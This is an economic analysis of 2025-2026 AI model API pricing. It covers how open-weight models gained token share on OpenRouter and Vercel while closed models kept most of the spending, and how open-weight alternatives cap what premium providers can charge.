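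*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens, without seeing the text. Open-weight models grew to about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, and the study describes roughly 30% as an equilibrium. More than half of open-weight tokens went to role-play and storytelling, and 15% to 20% to programming. On the trend line across models, a 10% lower average price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more total use, which seems to be the figure most favourable to frontier providers. The study concludes that demand is relatively insensitive to price and that closed providers keep pricing power for critical work.

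The flat line doesn't support that conclusion, because it compares different models and leaves out their quality. Suppose a premium model costs $3 per million tokens, a cheap one costs $0.30, and each sells a billion tokens a day. A line plotting usage against price through these two points is flat, as if price made no difference. But people pay ten times as much for the premium model because it is better. If its developer raised the price to $4, many of them might leave, and the two points don't show how many. Aubakirova and colleagues say they did not try to establish cause and effect.

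Demirer and colleagues measured the price response among open-weight models because several hosting providers sell the same weights at different prices. Using 32,539 daily observations, they got an elasticity of −0.55 when they compared all hosts and models together, and −1.08 when they compared only hosts of the same model. The estimate was −1.11 when they also allowed for lasting differences between hosts and for daily changes in each model's popularity.

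Even this better estimate covers only the choice between hosts of the same model. Changing hosts is far easier than changing models, so customers should respond more strongly to a host's price than to the price of open-weight models as a whole. OpenRouter's software also picks hosts for customers partly by price, so some of the measured response comes from the software rather than from customers' own choices. The estimate excludes closed models because their prices rarely change. Weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weekly observations, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models.

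In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student paper from New York University, Lisk (2026) tried to include closed models. He sorted each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value groups and treated each group as one product. A group's average price changes when customers switch between its models, even if list prices stay the same. Using weekly data from August 2025 to February 2026, he estimated an average elasticity of −0.78. The table shows what each estimate implies for a seller that cuts its price by 10%.

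| Estimate | What it compares | Elasticity | Change in use | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | different models, ignoring quality | about −0.06 | +1% | −9% |
| Demirer and colleagues, first version | different open-weight models and hosts | −0.55 | +6% | −5% |
| Lisk | groups of one developer's models | −0.78 | +9% | −2% |
| Demirer and colleagues, preferred version | hosts of the same open-weight model | −1.11 | +12% | +1% |

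Lisk's main result is that open-weight and closed models were weak substitutes for each other. When one product's price rose by 10%, use of a typical rival rose by about 1.3% if both were open-weight or both closed, and by less than 0.1% if one was open-weight and the other closed. Substitution within each group was about 15 times as strong as substitution between them. On this evidence, price competition among open-weight models had little effect on closed ones.

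There are reasons to be cautious about Lisk's results. His elasticity moves from −0.78 to −1.10 when he changes his assumption about how much AI use happens outside OpenRouter, though the ratio of 15 hardly changes. He also divided models only into open-weight and closed, so his method could not show whether the more important division is between cheap and premium models, with Google's cheap Gemini models competing mainly with DeepSeek. His data also end before the surge in open-weight use in the spring of 2026.

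Recent price cuts don't yet show clearly how price affects the use of premium models, because Anthropic cut the prices of its top model when it released new versions. A rise in use could come from either the lower price or the better model.

### How premium models lose their share

In mid-2025, lower prices alone moved few customers to open-weight models. Nagle and Yue (2025) found in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that closed models had on average 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and over 95% of its revenue. Between May and September, closed models averaged $1.86 per million tokens and open-weight models $0.23, according to MIT Sloan.

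Nagle and Yue then looked for customers who used a closed model when an open-weight model with better benchmark scores cost less. Moving all that use to the higher-scoring, cheaper models would have cut average prices by more than 70%. They estimate that the whole market missed $24.8 billion in savings in 2025, and suggest that switching costs, brand loyalty or poor information held customers back. But benchmark scores tend to overstate how well open-weight models perform, and a lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower cost per accepted result. Some of those customers had probably tried the cheaper model and found it worse for their work, so $24.8 billion is more plausibly a ceiling on the savings than an estimate of them.

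Premium models lose their position quickly, but mainly to better models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) followed every model version sold on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. A typical frontier version's revenue share halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by 96% in a year. Newer versions from other developers took about four-fifths of the lost share, or two-thirds under a different definition of a frontier version. The developer's own newer versions took a tenth to a third, and price competition accounted for almost none of the loss.

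This can be consistent with Fradkin's finding that a new Claude mostly replaced the old one, because Fradkin looked at the level of use in the weeks around a launch, while Zhang and colleagues measured shares over a year. A model's share can collapse even if its customers stay, as long as use of other models grows faster. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year. Among frontier versions still on sale after a year, median revenue was only 8% lower than at the start, or 39% lower under the other definition. But OpenRouter has grown faster than the large developers, and if it had grown only at their pace, the drop would have been 67% to 78%.

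The speed of the decline depends on the type of work. In programming, a frontier version lost half its share in about nine weeks, and in role-play it took seven months. Share didn't decline in translation, presumably because older models already translate well enough. Zhang and colleagues don't separate open-weight rivals from closed ones, so their four-fifths figure includes share that Anthropic lost to Google and OpenAI.

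### Token shares and spending shares in 2026

The 30% equilibrium did not last. In April 2026, the Chinese developers that release open-weight models had 52% of the tokens tracked in Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), up from 15% a year earlier. This count is by developer, so it may include some Alibaba models whose weights are not public. On 2 June, the investor Tomasz Tunguz calculated that open-weight models had 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens he could classify as open-weight or closed.

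Later accounts are less exact. In July, *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) put Chinese open-weight models alone at more than half of use. NeuronFeed's *Open-weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*, a summary of a Mozilla report covering Kimi K3, states that the seven most-used models on OpenRouter all had open weights.

Small differences between such figures mean little, because estimates vary widely even for 2025. Nagle and Yue found an average open-weight share of 20%. Demirer and colleagues chart a rise to 45% in August and a fall to 25% by December, although their introduction puts the share consistently below 30%. Aubakirova and colleagues found about a third in late 2025. The estimates probably differ partly because the studies treat free and rarely used models differently, but the rise to 69% is too large to be explained by such differences.

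Spending has shifted much less than token use. If open-weight models are ten times cheaper, a 69% share of tokens is 18% of spending, and they would need 91% of tokens to reach half of spending. At the roughly fivefold price difference in Menlo's averages, 69% of tokens would be 29% of spending. Codesota applied current average prices to each developer's April tokens and estimated that the Chinese developers had about 22% of spending for their 52% of tokens. Anthropic had 12.3% of tokens and 46.3% of spending.

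It is hard to tell from Anthropic's figures whether cheaper models took its sales or added new use. Its share of tokens halved in a year, from 24.7% to 12.3%, while the number of tokens it sold grew 5.5-fold. To keep its old share, it would have had to sell about 9.5 trillion more tokens over the four weeks that Codesota measured. Those tokens would have cost customers about $75 million at Anthropic's average price of $7.95 per million, compared with less than $3 million at DeepSeek's average price. Some of that work would have gone to Claude if nothing cheaper existed, but many customers would have done less of it or none. Codesota describes the market as stratifying, with premium developers keeping the money while most tokens go elsewhere.

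Token share also overstates the share of work open-weight models do if they need more tokens for the same task, as Kimi K3 did. If open-weight models generally needed 1.5 times as many tokens, their 69% of tokens would correspond to about 60% of the work.

### Spending on closed models kept rising

The table compounds the monthly growth rates of tokens and spending on Vercel's gateway, which Vercel published in *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) for May, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) for June and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* for July.

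| Month in 2026 | All tokens (April = 100) | All spending (April = 100) | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 100 | 100 | 11% | under 4% |
| May | 120 | 143 | at least 17% | under 4% |
| June | 155 | 182 | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 245 | 249 | 36% | nearly 9% |

The open-weight share of tokens more than tripled in three months. In the same period, spending on closed models more than doubled, from at most 100 to about 226 on the table's scale, and the number of tokens they processed rose by about three-quarters. If open-weight models had mostly been replacing closed ones for existing work, spending on closed models should have stalled or fallen.

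The average price per token rose almost 20% in May, even though DeepSeek went from under 1% of the gateway's tokens to 17% that month. Anthropic's share of spending also grew, from 61% to 65%, so customers were buying more of both the expensive models and the cheapest ones. By June, Anthropic had 32% of tokens and its share of spending was back at 61%, according to Constellation Research. The average price was flat in June and fell 13.6% in July, ending close to its April level.

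July was the first month in which open-weight models accounted for a noticeable share of spending. Total spending rose 37%, and about a fifth of the increase went to open-weight models. Their average price per token rose by more than half, perhaps because customers tried more expensive models such as the newly launched Kimi K3. Spending on closed models still grew by about 30%, but the number of tokens used grew by about 43%. Customers therefore paid roughly 9% less per closed-model token, either because prices fell or because they chose cheaper closed models.

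The clearest case of substitution on Vercel's AI Gateway involves a model family that was already cheap. Google's share of the tokens used by personal-assistant apps fell by more than half in July, while DeepSeek's more than tripled, and Vercel found that most of Google's lost share went to DeepSeek. If tokens for these apps grew as fast as the gateway as a whole, about 59%, Google's tokens fell by at least a fifth. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026) reports that Google led the gateway in volume in the spring while Anthropic led in spending. The use that Google, a frontier provider, lost to DeepSeek was therefore probably mostly inexpensive Gemini use rather than premium use.

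Vercel's totals include customers who joined during these months. A company that switches from buying Claude directly to buying it through the gateway raises the gateway's total for closed models without raising Anthropic's sales. Some of the growth in premium spending may therefore come from customers changing where they buy.

### What the marketplaces miss

Data from OpenRouter and Vercel covers only a small part of AI use. It excludes ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, including heavy coding use through Codex and Claude Code. It also excludes most large companies' direct contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the models that Amazon, Microsoft and Google resell through their own clouds. Nearly all of the subscriptions and most of the contracts are for closed models, so marketplace data overstates the open-weight share of the whole market. Menlo's survey put the open-weight share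 of business usage at 19% in 2026, compared with 69% on OpenRouter.

Marketplace data also exclude open-weight models that companies run themselves. Aubakirova and colleagues note that these models are especially likely to be small, so use of small models may be growing elsewhere even as their share of OpenRouter falls.

Nagle and Yue estimated that OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market in 2025, and its share is probably still small. Asplund estimated OpenRouter's revenue at $140 million a year in July 2026. If that came entirely from a fee of about 5.5%, its customers were spending about $2.5 billion a year. Azeem Azhar, in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, estimates that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026, which would give OpenRouter about 2%. This calculation is rough because Asplund's figures are inconsistent. A near tripling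 of tokens and a 60% fall in revenue per token would have raised OpenRouter's revenue by about a fifth since March, but he reports growth of 29% a month.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual in that most are app developers who chose a service that lets them change models by editing one line. Zhang and colleagues describe them as the buyers most sensitive to price and capability. Large companies that have tested a model and built it into their systems probably switch more slowly. In consumer products such as ChatGPT, the provider usually changes the default model, so users leave old versions at least as fast as on OpenRouter but stay with the same company. If cheap models were replacing premium ones, the effect should appear first on OpenRouter, so the continued growth in Anthropic's tokens there is stronger evidence against replacement than similar growth elsewhere would be.

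### How much premium use has moved

Companies such as Lindy and Detail have clearly moved premium use to cheaper models, which is a gross loss for the frontier providers. The marketplaces don't show a net loss, because other customers, and often the ones that switched, added more premium use than was lost.

Vercel's July figures give a rough upper limit on the closed-model sales lost to open-weight models there. Open-weight models processed 36 tokens for every 64 that closed models did. If customers had sent all the open-weight work to closed models at the average closed price, spending on closed models would have been about 56% higher. Actual losses must have been smaller, because closed tokens cost nearly six times as much on average and some of the work would not have been worth doing at that price. The same calculation for OpenRouter in June gives a limit of more than 200%, which is too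 high to be informative. Much of the open-weight use on both platforms is probably new, but the published totals fit anything from almost no lost premium sales to a substantial amount.

OpenRouter and Vercel could narrow this range with records they already hold, by comparing each customer's spending on closed models before and after it first made substantial use of an open-weight one. The three weeks in 2026 when Claude Fable 5 was unavailable would make an even better test. The records would show how many of its users switched to another Claude model, to OpenAI or Google, or to an open-weight model. The number who stayed with the open-weight model after Fable returned would directly measure substitution.

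## How an open model limits what a premium model can charge

An open-weight model can hold down the price of a premium model without taking any of its customers. A company that uses Claude for everything but knows a cheaper model would do most of the work nearly as well can bargain for a discount or leave after the next price rise. Testing whether this happens requires data on prices and providers' costs of serving customers, because market shares can't show it.

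### Pricing power, revenue, share and profit

Pricing power is the ability to keep the price above the cost of serving a customer without losing the customer. That cost includes the chips, electricity and other resources a provider uses to answer the customer's requests, but not training, because another request doesn't add to the training bill. If a task costs $1.00 to serve and sells for $2.75, the markup is $1.75 and the margin (markup divided by price) is 64%.

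The table shows an invented provider in five situations. Tasks and totals are per month.

| Situation | Tasks sold | Market share | Price | Cost of serving | Margin | Revenue | Training and other fixed costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100m | 50% | $2.75 | $1.00 | 64% | $275m | $120m | $55m |
| Cheap rivals enlarge the market | 100m | 20% | $2.75 | $1.00 | 64% | $275m | $120m | $55m |
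| Price war in the larger market | 250m | 50% | $1.50 | $1.00 | 33% | $375m | $120m | $5m |
| Larger training run | 100m | 50% | $2.75 | $1.00 | 64% | $275m | $200m | −$25m |
| Cheaper serving | 100m | 50% | $1.10 | $0.40 | 64% | $110m | $120m | −$50m |

When cheap rivals enlarge the market, the provider loses more than half its market share but keeps all its pricing power. In the price war, its revenue reaches a record, but its margin falls to about half its old level. A larger training run pushes the company into loss even though customers pay the same markup as before. A 60% price cut leaves the margin unchanged if the cost of serving the model also falls by 60%, so a falling price alone doesn't show that competitors have weakened a provider.

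Real marketplaces resemble the case of the enlarged market, at least in their shares of tokens and spending. In late November 2026 open-weight models had 78% of the tokens on OpenRouter, up from 31% a year earlier, yet closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the spending, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). On Vercel's gateway, open-weight models had 56% of tokens and 14% of spending in August, according to Vaughan-Nichols (2026) in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*. Neither marketplace has data on what the closed models cost to serve, so these figures don't give their margins. Outsiders usually use the gross margin in a company's accounts instead. That figure averages over all models and customers, and Nicolas (2026) points out in *The moat is moot* that Anthropic's gross margin changes a good deal depending on how cloud partners' fees and computing for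 free users are counted.

### A ceiling for one task

Suppose a buyer tries a task once, with either model, and a success is worth *V* dollars. A model that succeeds with probability *s* and costs *p* gives the buyer *s* × *V* − *p* on average. The buyer chooses the premium model as long as this is at least as much as the open-weight model gives, which puts a ceiling on the premium price:

premium price ≤ open price + (premium success rate − open success rate) × *V*

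In July, GLM-5.2 cost $0.47 per task and Claude Fable 5 cost $2.75. If their success rates were 60% and 85% (invented figures), a buyer choosing Fable 5 would pay $2.28 more per task for an extra 25 percentage points of success. That would be worth it only for tasks worth more than $2.28 ÷ 0.25 = $9.12. If Fable 5's price fell to $1.04 per task, the threshold would fall to $2.28.

| Value of a success | Most the buyer would pay for the premium model | Choice at $2.75 | Choice at $1.04 |
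|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.72 | open-weight | open-weight |
| $5 | $1.72 | open-weight | premium |
| $10 | $2.97 | premium | premium |
| $100 | $25.47 | premium | premium |

A company with all four kinds of task would divide its work between the models, even though the premium model is better at every kind. If the premium provider cuts its price from $2.75 to $1.04 per task, it wins back the tasks worth between $2.28 and $9.12 but earns $1.71 less on each task it already had. If a task costs $0.50 to serve, the markup falls from $2.25 to $0.54, and the provider has to sell more than four times as many tasks to earn the same total.

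These figures would let the provider charge $25 for the most valuable tasks, far more than anyone paid for an average task in July. Actual prices were lower because the open-weight model isn't the only alternative. If OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at $1.04, succeeds 83% of the time, the price ceiling for a task worth $100 drops from $25.47 to $3.04. The open-weight model still sets the lower ceiling for tasks worth less than about $2.50, and Sol sets it above that. The success rates are invented, but whenever a closed rival is both better and more expensive than the open-weight model, the open-weight model mainly limits prices for low-value work and the closed rival limits them for valuable work.

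The software company Rippling fits this pattern. In May 2026, Anthropic's models did 57% of its engineers' coding work and OpenAI's did 16%. The Information's *Anthropic's Margin is OpenAI's Opportunity* reports that the positions have since reversed and attributes the change to OpenAI's efforts to undercut Anthropic on price.

The ceiling is much lower if buyers can check answers for free and retry until one passes. Either model then eventually gives them a correct result, so they compare only the cost of getting one, regardless of what the task is worth. An open-weight model that costs $0.47 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time costs $0.78 per accepted result, which limits the premium model to $0.67 per attempt. According to Interconnects' *open and closed models are on different*, coding agents were the first large market in which customers kept paying a substantial premium for better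 models. This is the opposite of what the calculation predicts for coding, where automatic tests make many checks cheap. The likely reasons are that retries often fail like the first attempt and that programmers' time costs far more than tokens.

### Setting a price without winning the customer

The analyst Nick Patience said in October 2026 that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". Alderson had made a similar argument by the spring, drawing on the theory of contestable markets, in which even a sole seller keeps its price low if a rival could enter cheaply. He writes that if frontier providers raised their prices fivefold overnight, a huge number of customers would switch to open-weight models.

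The ceiling formula gives a rough idea of how many tasks the premium model would lose by raising its price. If it charged five times $2.75, it would keep only tasks worth more than $53.12 and lose those worth between $9.12 and $53.12. A provider could risk such an increase if its customers brought $100 tasks and no closed rival undercut it, but not if they mostly brought $10 tasks.

Alderson concedes that the theory assumes entrants have almost no costs they can't recover, which is plainly untrue of training a frontier model. The objection is weaker for hosting providers because they don't pay for training. If their prices rose, new providers would enter the market quickly, provided the licence allowed it.

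*Pricing AI Model Accuracy* (2025) shows in a formal model that a seller with no customers can still limit what its rival charges. It compares two sellers of AI models, one of which has lower rates of both false alarms and misses. If their miss rates differ by less than their false-alarm rates, the better seller wins the whole market and the weaker one leaves. The better seller can still charge only half the difference in miss rates, because at any higher price the weaker seller would return and win customers. In the model's units, the maximum price is 0.10 for a 20-point difference and 0.05 for a 10-point difference.

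*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that DeepSeek, which releases open-weight models, has "anchored" the prices of Chinese model services since early 2025, even for customers who never moved to DeepSeek. This evidence is second-hand, and the Chinese providers were also competing with each other, so DeepSeek may not be the only influence on their prices.

The clearest American case involves a cheap model, GPT-5.6 Luna, whose price OpenAI cut by 80% in July 2026. Woolf reproduces OpenAI's chart of quality against cost per task, on which Luna at its old price would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro. Lower costs at OpenAI may also have contributed to the price cut.

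Frontier providers don't follow open-weight prices from day to day. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) recorded the list prices of 421 paid models daily from 22 August to 19 November and counted 732 changes, 97% of them on open-weight models. Nearly half of the open-weight models changed price at least once, compared with 6% of the closed ones. If open-weight models hold down closed developers' prices, they do so through occasional large price cuts and the prices of new versions.

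### The comparison with generic medicines

Alderson compares open-weight models to generic medicines. Once a generic is on sale, he writes, the large drug companies cut their prices to near the generic's and concentrate on new treatments that are a step ahead.

Two studies of model prices together indicate that developers kept charging high prices for the newest abilities while older ones became cheap, much as a new drug is expensive until its patent expires. *The Price of Progress* (2025) grouped models by their scores on the GPQA science questions and tracked the cheapest models in each group. Prices fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest-scoring group, but only 1.7 in the lowest. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models. Flagship prices had almost no steady trend, with time explaining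 only about 3% of their variation. Du tracked whichever model was the flagship at the time, while *The Price of Progress* tracked fixed levels of ability. Du's data end in March 2026, before the price cuts of that summer and autumn.

*The Price of Progress* also found a sudden drop in the price of closed models that scored between 40% and 60%, but no matching drop among open-weight models. The paper takes this as a hint that competition, as well as better technology, was pushing prices down. The drop doesn't show which competitors were responsible.

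Open-weight models differ from generic drugs in other ways. A patent protects a drug from copies for years, whereas open-weight models now match closed ones within months. A generic also contains the same active ingredient as the original, so a patient can switch without testing it first. An open-weight model is a different product that may fail on different tasks, so each buyer has to test it.

American drug companies have also often done the opposite of what Alderson describes, keeping the price of the original high for loyal patients and letting generics take most of the prescriptions. A frontier provider that did the same would lose most of its token volume but keep its margin on the rest. OpenRouter's figures fit that outcome as well as Alderson's.

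### When the limit is weak

A buyer's threat to switch to an open-weight model is credible only if a provider has the computing capacity to serve them, and that capacity is scarce. Moonshot ran short after it launched Kimi K3. If many of Anthropic's customers left at once, hosting providers might not have the chips to serve them, although Anthropic would then have chips to spare. Higher prices for open-weight models also directly raise the limit on what a premium model can charge. In February 2026 Z.ai raised its prices by 67% to 100% with GLM-5, and in July DeepSeek began charging double at peak hours for its top model, according to ifeng's *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (2026). Moonshot priced K3 the same as Claude Sonnet's standard rate.

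Scarcity also makes margins harder to interpret. *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (2026) studies a provider with limited capacity that prices requests as they arrive. If it sells too much cheaply early on, it has to turn away later customers who would have paid more, so its price should cover that lost sale as well as the electricity and chips. A high margin in a year of shortage may reflect only the shortage, and it would then shrink as new data centres open. Chip makers, rather than model providers, may also take much of the gain from scarcity. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that the supply of computing is concentrated in a few powerful companies and will probably stay so.

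Errors that nobody notices also raise the ceiling. If a wrong answer costs the buyer a further *D* dollars, the formula uses *V* + *D* in place of *V*. For a contract summary worth $20 in which a mistake would cost $500, the ceiling becomes $0.47 + 0.25 × $520 = $130.47. Many buyers in that position would have a lawyer check every summary, whichever model wrote it. The lawyer would catch most of the mistakes, so the premium model would only reduce the number of rejected drafts. Costly errors therefore give a provider the most pricing power where checking is difficult or people skip it.

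A harness does not tie customers tightly to one provider. Woolf notes that programmers using independent harnesses such as OpenCode and Zed Agent can try a new model with a toggle, and Dubach ran Kimi K3 inside Anthropic's own Claude Code. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* finds more friction in stored memory and tool-calling formats, which still need adapting for each provider. *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, an essay that predicts shrinking margins for model companies, argues that the only real lock-in comes when a customer has trained a model further on a provider's service, which it considers rare.

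Inertia can also work against premium models. Lambert observes that companies often set up an open-weight model once, find it good enough and never replace it. They may not switch back to a premium model for that task after a price cut, even if it is again the better choice under the formula.

Buyers will pay more for contractual guarantees and a supplier they trust. Alderson notes that OpenAI and its main rivals offer guaranteed service levels and legally binding commitments on confidentiality. A small hosting provider may offer neither, but large clouds also sell open-weight models under contract, so a business can often get a dependable supplier without paying for a frontier model. A company that trains an open-weight model on its own data may also raise the model's success rate, as Pinterest says it did, and this lowers the maximum price a frontier provider can charge. *The Economics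 of AI Foundation Models* (2025) treats open weights mainly as a way to make a model cheaper to adapt.

The limit is weakest for tasks that only the newest closed model can do. Because the open-weight model's success rate on them is zero, the ceiling on a $100 task rises from $25.47 to $85. Often, though, a person could do the work instead, and if that person charges $60 and always succeeds, the ceiling falls to $45. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that either kind of model can handle tasks of under eight hours, while closed models can handle tasks of eight to twelve hours about four months before open-weight ones. Pricing power over any one of these longer tasks would therefore last about four months, and a provider can keep its pricing power only by continually adding tasks that open-weight models can't yet do.

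### How providers can respond

A provider with several model tiers can charge different prices for tasks of different value. Suppose its customers have 300 tasks worth $5 each and 100 worth $20 each, and its top model costs $0.50 per task to serve. At a single price of $1.72, the provider wins all 400 tasks and earns $488 after serving costs. At $5.47, it wins only the $20 tasks and earns $497. If it adds a smaller model that succeeds 75% of the time and costs $0.30 per task to serve, it can charge $1.22 for that model on the $5 tasks. It can then charge no more than $3.22 for the top model, because at a higher price customers with $20 tasks would also choose the smaller one. The two models together earn the provider $548 after serving costs.

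The provider's own smaller model now also limits what it can charge for the top model. If there were only 100 of the $5 tasks, selling both models would earn $364, less than selling the top model alone at $5.47. Selling both earns more when there is a lot of low-value work, or when rivals have already pushed down the price of the top model.

Buyers can also combine cheap products to replace an expensive one. *Arbitrage-free Data Pricing* (2026) studies this problem for sellers of data and machine learning models, who often offer versions of different accuracy. With language models, buyers usually do this by retrying a cheap model when its answer fails a check. If checking is free and failures are independent, the smaller model in the example costs $1.63 per accepted result and the top model $3.79, so nobody would buy the top model.

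A provider could leave low-priced work to open-weight models altogether. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* warns against this, using the example of American steel. From the 1960s, small mills such as Nucor's entered at the bottom of the market by making rebar, the bars that reinforce concrete. The large steelmakers gave up that low-margin product, which raised their average margin for a while. The small mills then moved up into structural steel and sheet metal, and Nucor is now the largest American steelmaker. AI differs from steel in that the best models keep gaining abilities that nobody sold before, whereas steelmakers had a fairly fixed range of products to retreat to.

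Providers can also lower prices selectively by discounting cached input. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* notes that a provider can pass the savings from caching on to customers, keep them as margin or spend them on quality. If it passes them on, most of the benefit goes to customers who run agents for hours, who also gain most from switching to a cheaper model. The discount also discourages them from changing models mid-session.

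Subscriptions hide the price of each task. Suppose a customer has 100 tasks a month worth $1 each and ten worth $10 each. At a uniform price, the provider earns most by charging $0.72 a task, which brings in $79.20. A monthly fee could reach $101.70, the sum of the price ceilings on all 110 tasks, if the subscription were the only way to get the model. The provider has to serve the low-value tasks too, which helps explain why plans have usage caps.

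If customers want the harness more than the model inside it, a provider can bundle the two. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) concludes that open-weight competition mainly affects the model itself rather than the other services in the bundle. It adds that a company that depends mostly on selling the model may lose margin before it has built up those other services. Interconnects expects frontier companies to go further over the coming years and delay outside developers' access to their best models, which would save capacity for profitable uses and hinder distillation. Customers who wanted the newest model would then have to use the provider's own products.

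A provider whose charges are below the ceiling can also earn more without changing its prices, by making its model reason for longer. In an example from *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026), two providers charge 25% above their costs, and each percentage point of accuracy is worth two cents to the user. The stronger provider's model can answer briefly, at 70% accuracy and a cost of $0.25, or at length, at 90% and $1.00. The brief answer is worth $1.09 more to the user than its price, and the long one $0.55 more. The provider earns 6 cents from the brief answer and 25 cents from the long one. The weaker provider's best offer is worth only $0.38 more than its price, so the user stays with the stronger provider in either case. That provider therefore earns more by giving the long answer, even though the user would be better off with the brief one.

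Frequent releases may be the most effective response. Nicolas argues that open-weight models turn each model into a commodity, but that Anthropic and OpenAI release a new one about every eight weeks and move their premium onto it. He reports that closed models on OpenRouter cost 4.3 times as much per token as open-weight ones in January 2026 and 6.2 times as much in October. But the difference in what customers paid, which the ceiling formula depends on, fell from $0.93 to about $0.44 per million tokens. Neither the ratio nor the difference tracks the price of a fixed task, because agents now send far more tokens per request and most of these are cheap cached text.

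### What happens to the ceiling if the gap changes

If open-weight models matched the premium model's success rate, the ceiling on its price would fall to the open price, whatever the task was worth. In the example that is $0.47, which is less than the $0.50 the provider spends to serve the task. The provider could still charge more for its harness, its contracts or an answering style that some users prefer. Fradkin calls a difference in style horizontal, meaning that buyers disagree about which model is better, and notes that it lets even a seller without the most capable model charge a markup. If Moonshot's licence gave it a share of every host's revenue, the open price would also stay above the cost of serving.

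A constant gap has less predictable effects. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) models businesses that can either pay a fee for a better closed model or use a weaker open one for free. The fee at which a given business is indifferent is proportional to

*q*<sub>A</sub><sup>β</sup> − *q*<sub>B</sub><sup>β</sup>

where *q*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>B</sub> are the quality of the closed and the open model, and β is larger when the business gets more out of additional computing. If β is 1, only the gap matters. If β is 2, qualities of 10 and 9 give 19, while qualities of 20 and 19 give 39, so the same gap supports twice the fee once both models have improved. If β is one half, the fee falls by about 30%. A steady lag of three months could therefore go with rising or falling premiums, depending on how much more customers can do with better models.

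If developers stopped releasing open weights, models already downloaded would still work, and the price ceiling on existing tasks would rise only slowly. For the $10 task, improving the premium model from 85% to 95% would raise the ceiling from $2.97 to $3.97. New tasks would have no open-weight ceiling. Alderson says he would readily pay ten times today's prices, and fears that a handful of companies could then capture that difference. He imagines China merging its laboratories into one or two, as it did with its train makers. Closed rivals would still limit each other's prices as long as they were willing to undercut one another. Alderson also acknowledges that better hardware may make it easier to train a good-enough model.

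A free open-weight model also limits what its own developer can charge for a paid one, which gives the developer a reason to stop publishing weights. In October 2026 Meta released its closed model Muse Wonder and three days later published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. *Patience* predicts that the free model will be good enough for many of the buyers Meta needs for the paid one.

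## Frontier prices, revenue and margins in 2026

In the second half of 2026, frontier prices fell furthest where open-weight models do the work nearly as well, as we would expect if open-weight models limit what premium models can charge. The price per token of OpenAI's smallest model fell by about 90%, while the list prices of the most capable models fell by 20%. But Anthropic and OpenAI were also undercutting each other and finding cheaper ways to run their models. The accounts Anthropic published before it sold shares to the public in November help to separate these causes, though only for one company and only to the end of September.

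### Prices from March to December

OpenAI doubled its flagship prices in the spring, from $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for GPT-5.4 in March to $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5 in April. According to *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (Tunguz, 2026), Google's prices had been tripling every year, while Anthropic's had stayed flat or fallen. Tunguz concluded in May that cash was tight and that all three companies now cared more about margins than market share. Ten weeks later, OpenAI cut the price of one model by 80%.

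The table lists the main changes from June, mostly from Woolf's timeline. The first three price columns show prices per million tokens. The last column shows the cost of the coding turn priced earlier for Fable 5 and 5.1, with 100,000 cached tokens, 2,000 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Input | Output | Cached input | One turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.00 | 17.0¢ |
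| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $0.50 | 9.0¢ |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $6.00 | $0.10 | 1.8¢ |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 | 3.4¢ |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $0.50 | 8.5¢ |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, after price cut | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.02 | 0.4¢ |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, discounted | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.40 | 6.8¢ |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $0.25 | 9.5¢ |
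| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.00 | 17.0¢ |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 | 4.8¢ |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 | 3.4¢ |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | 0.2¢ |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.10 | 2.4¢ |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.20 | 7.6¢ |

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra soon after Fable 5.2, at the same prices of $8 and $40, and kept GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, has the same list price as GPT-6 Luna.

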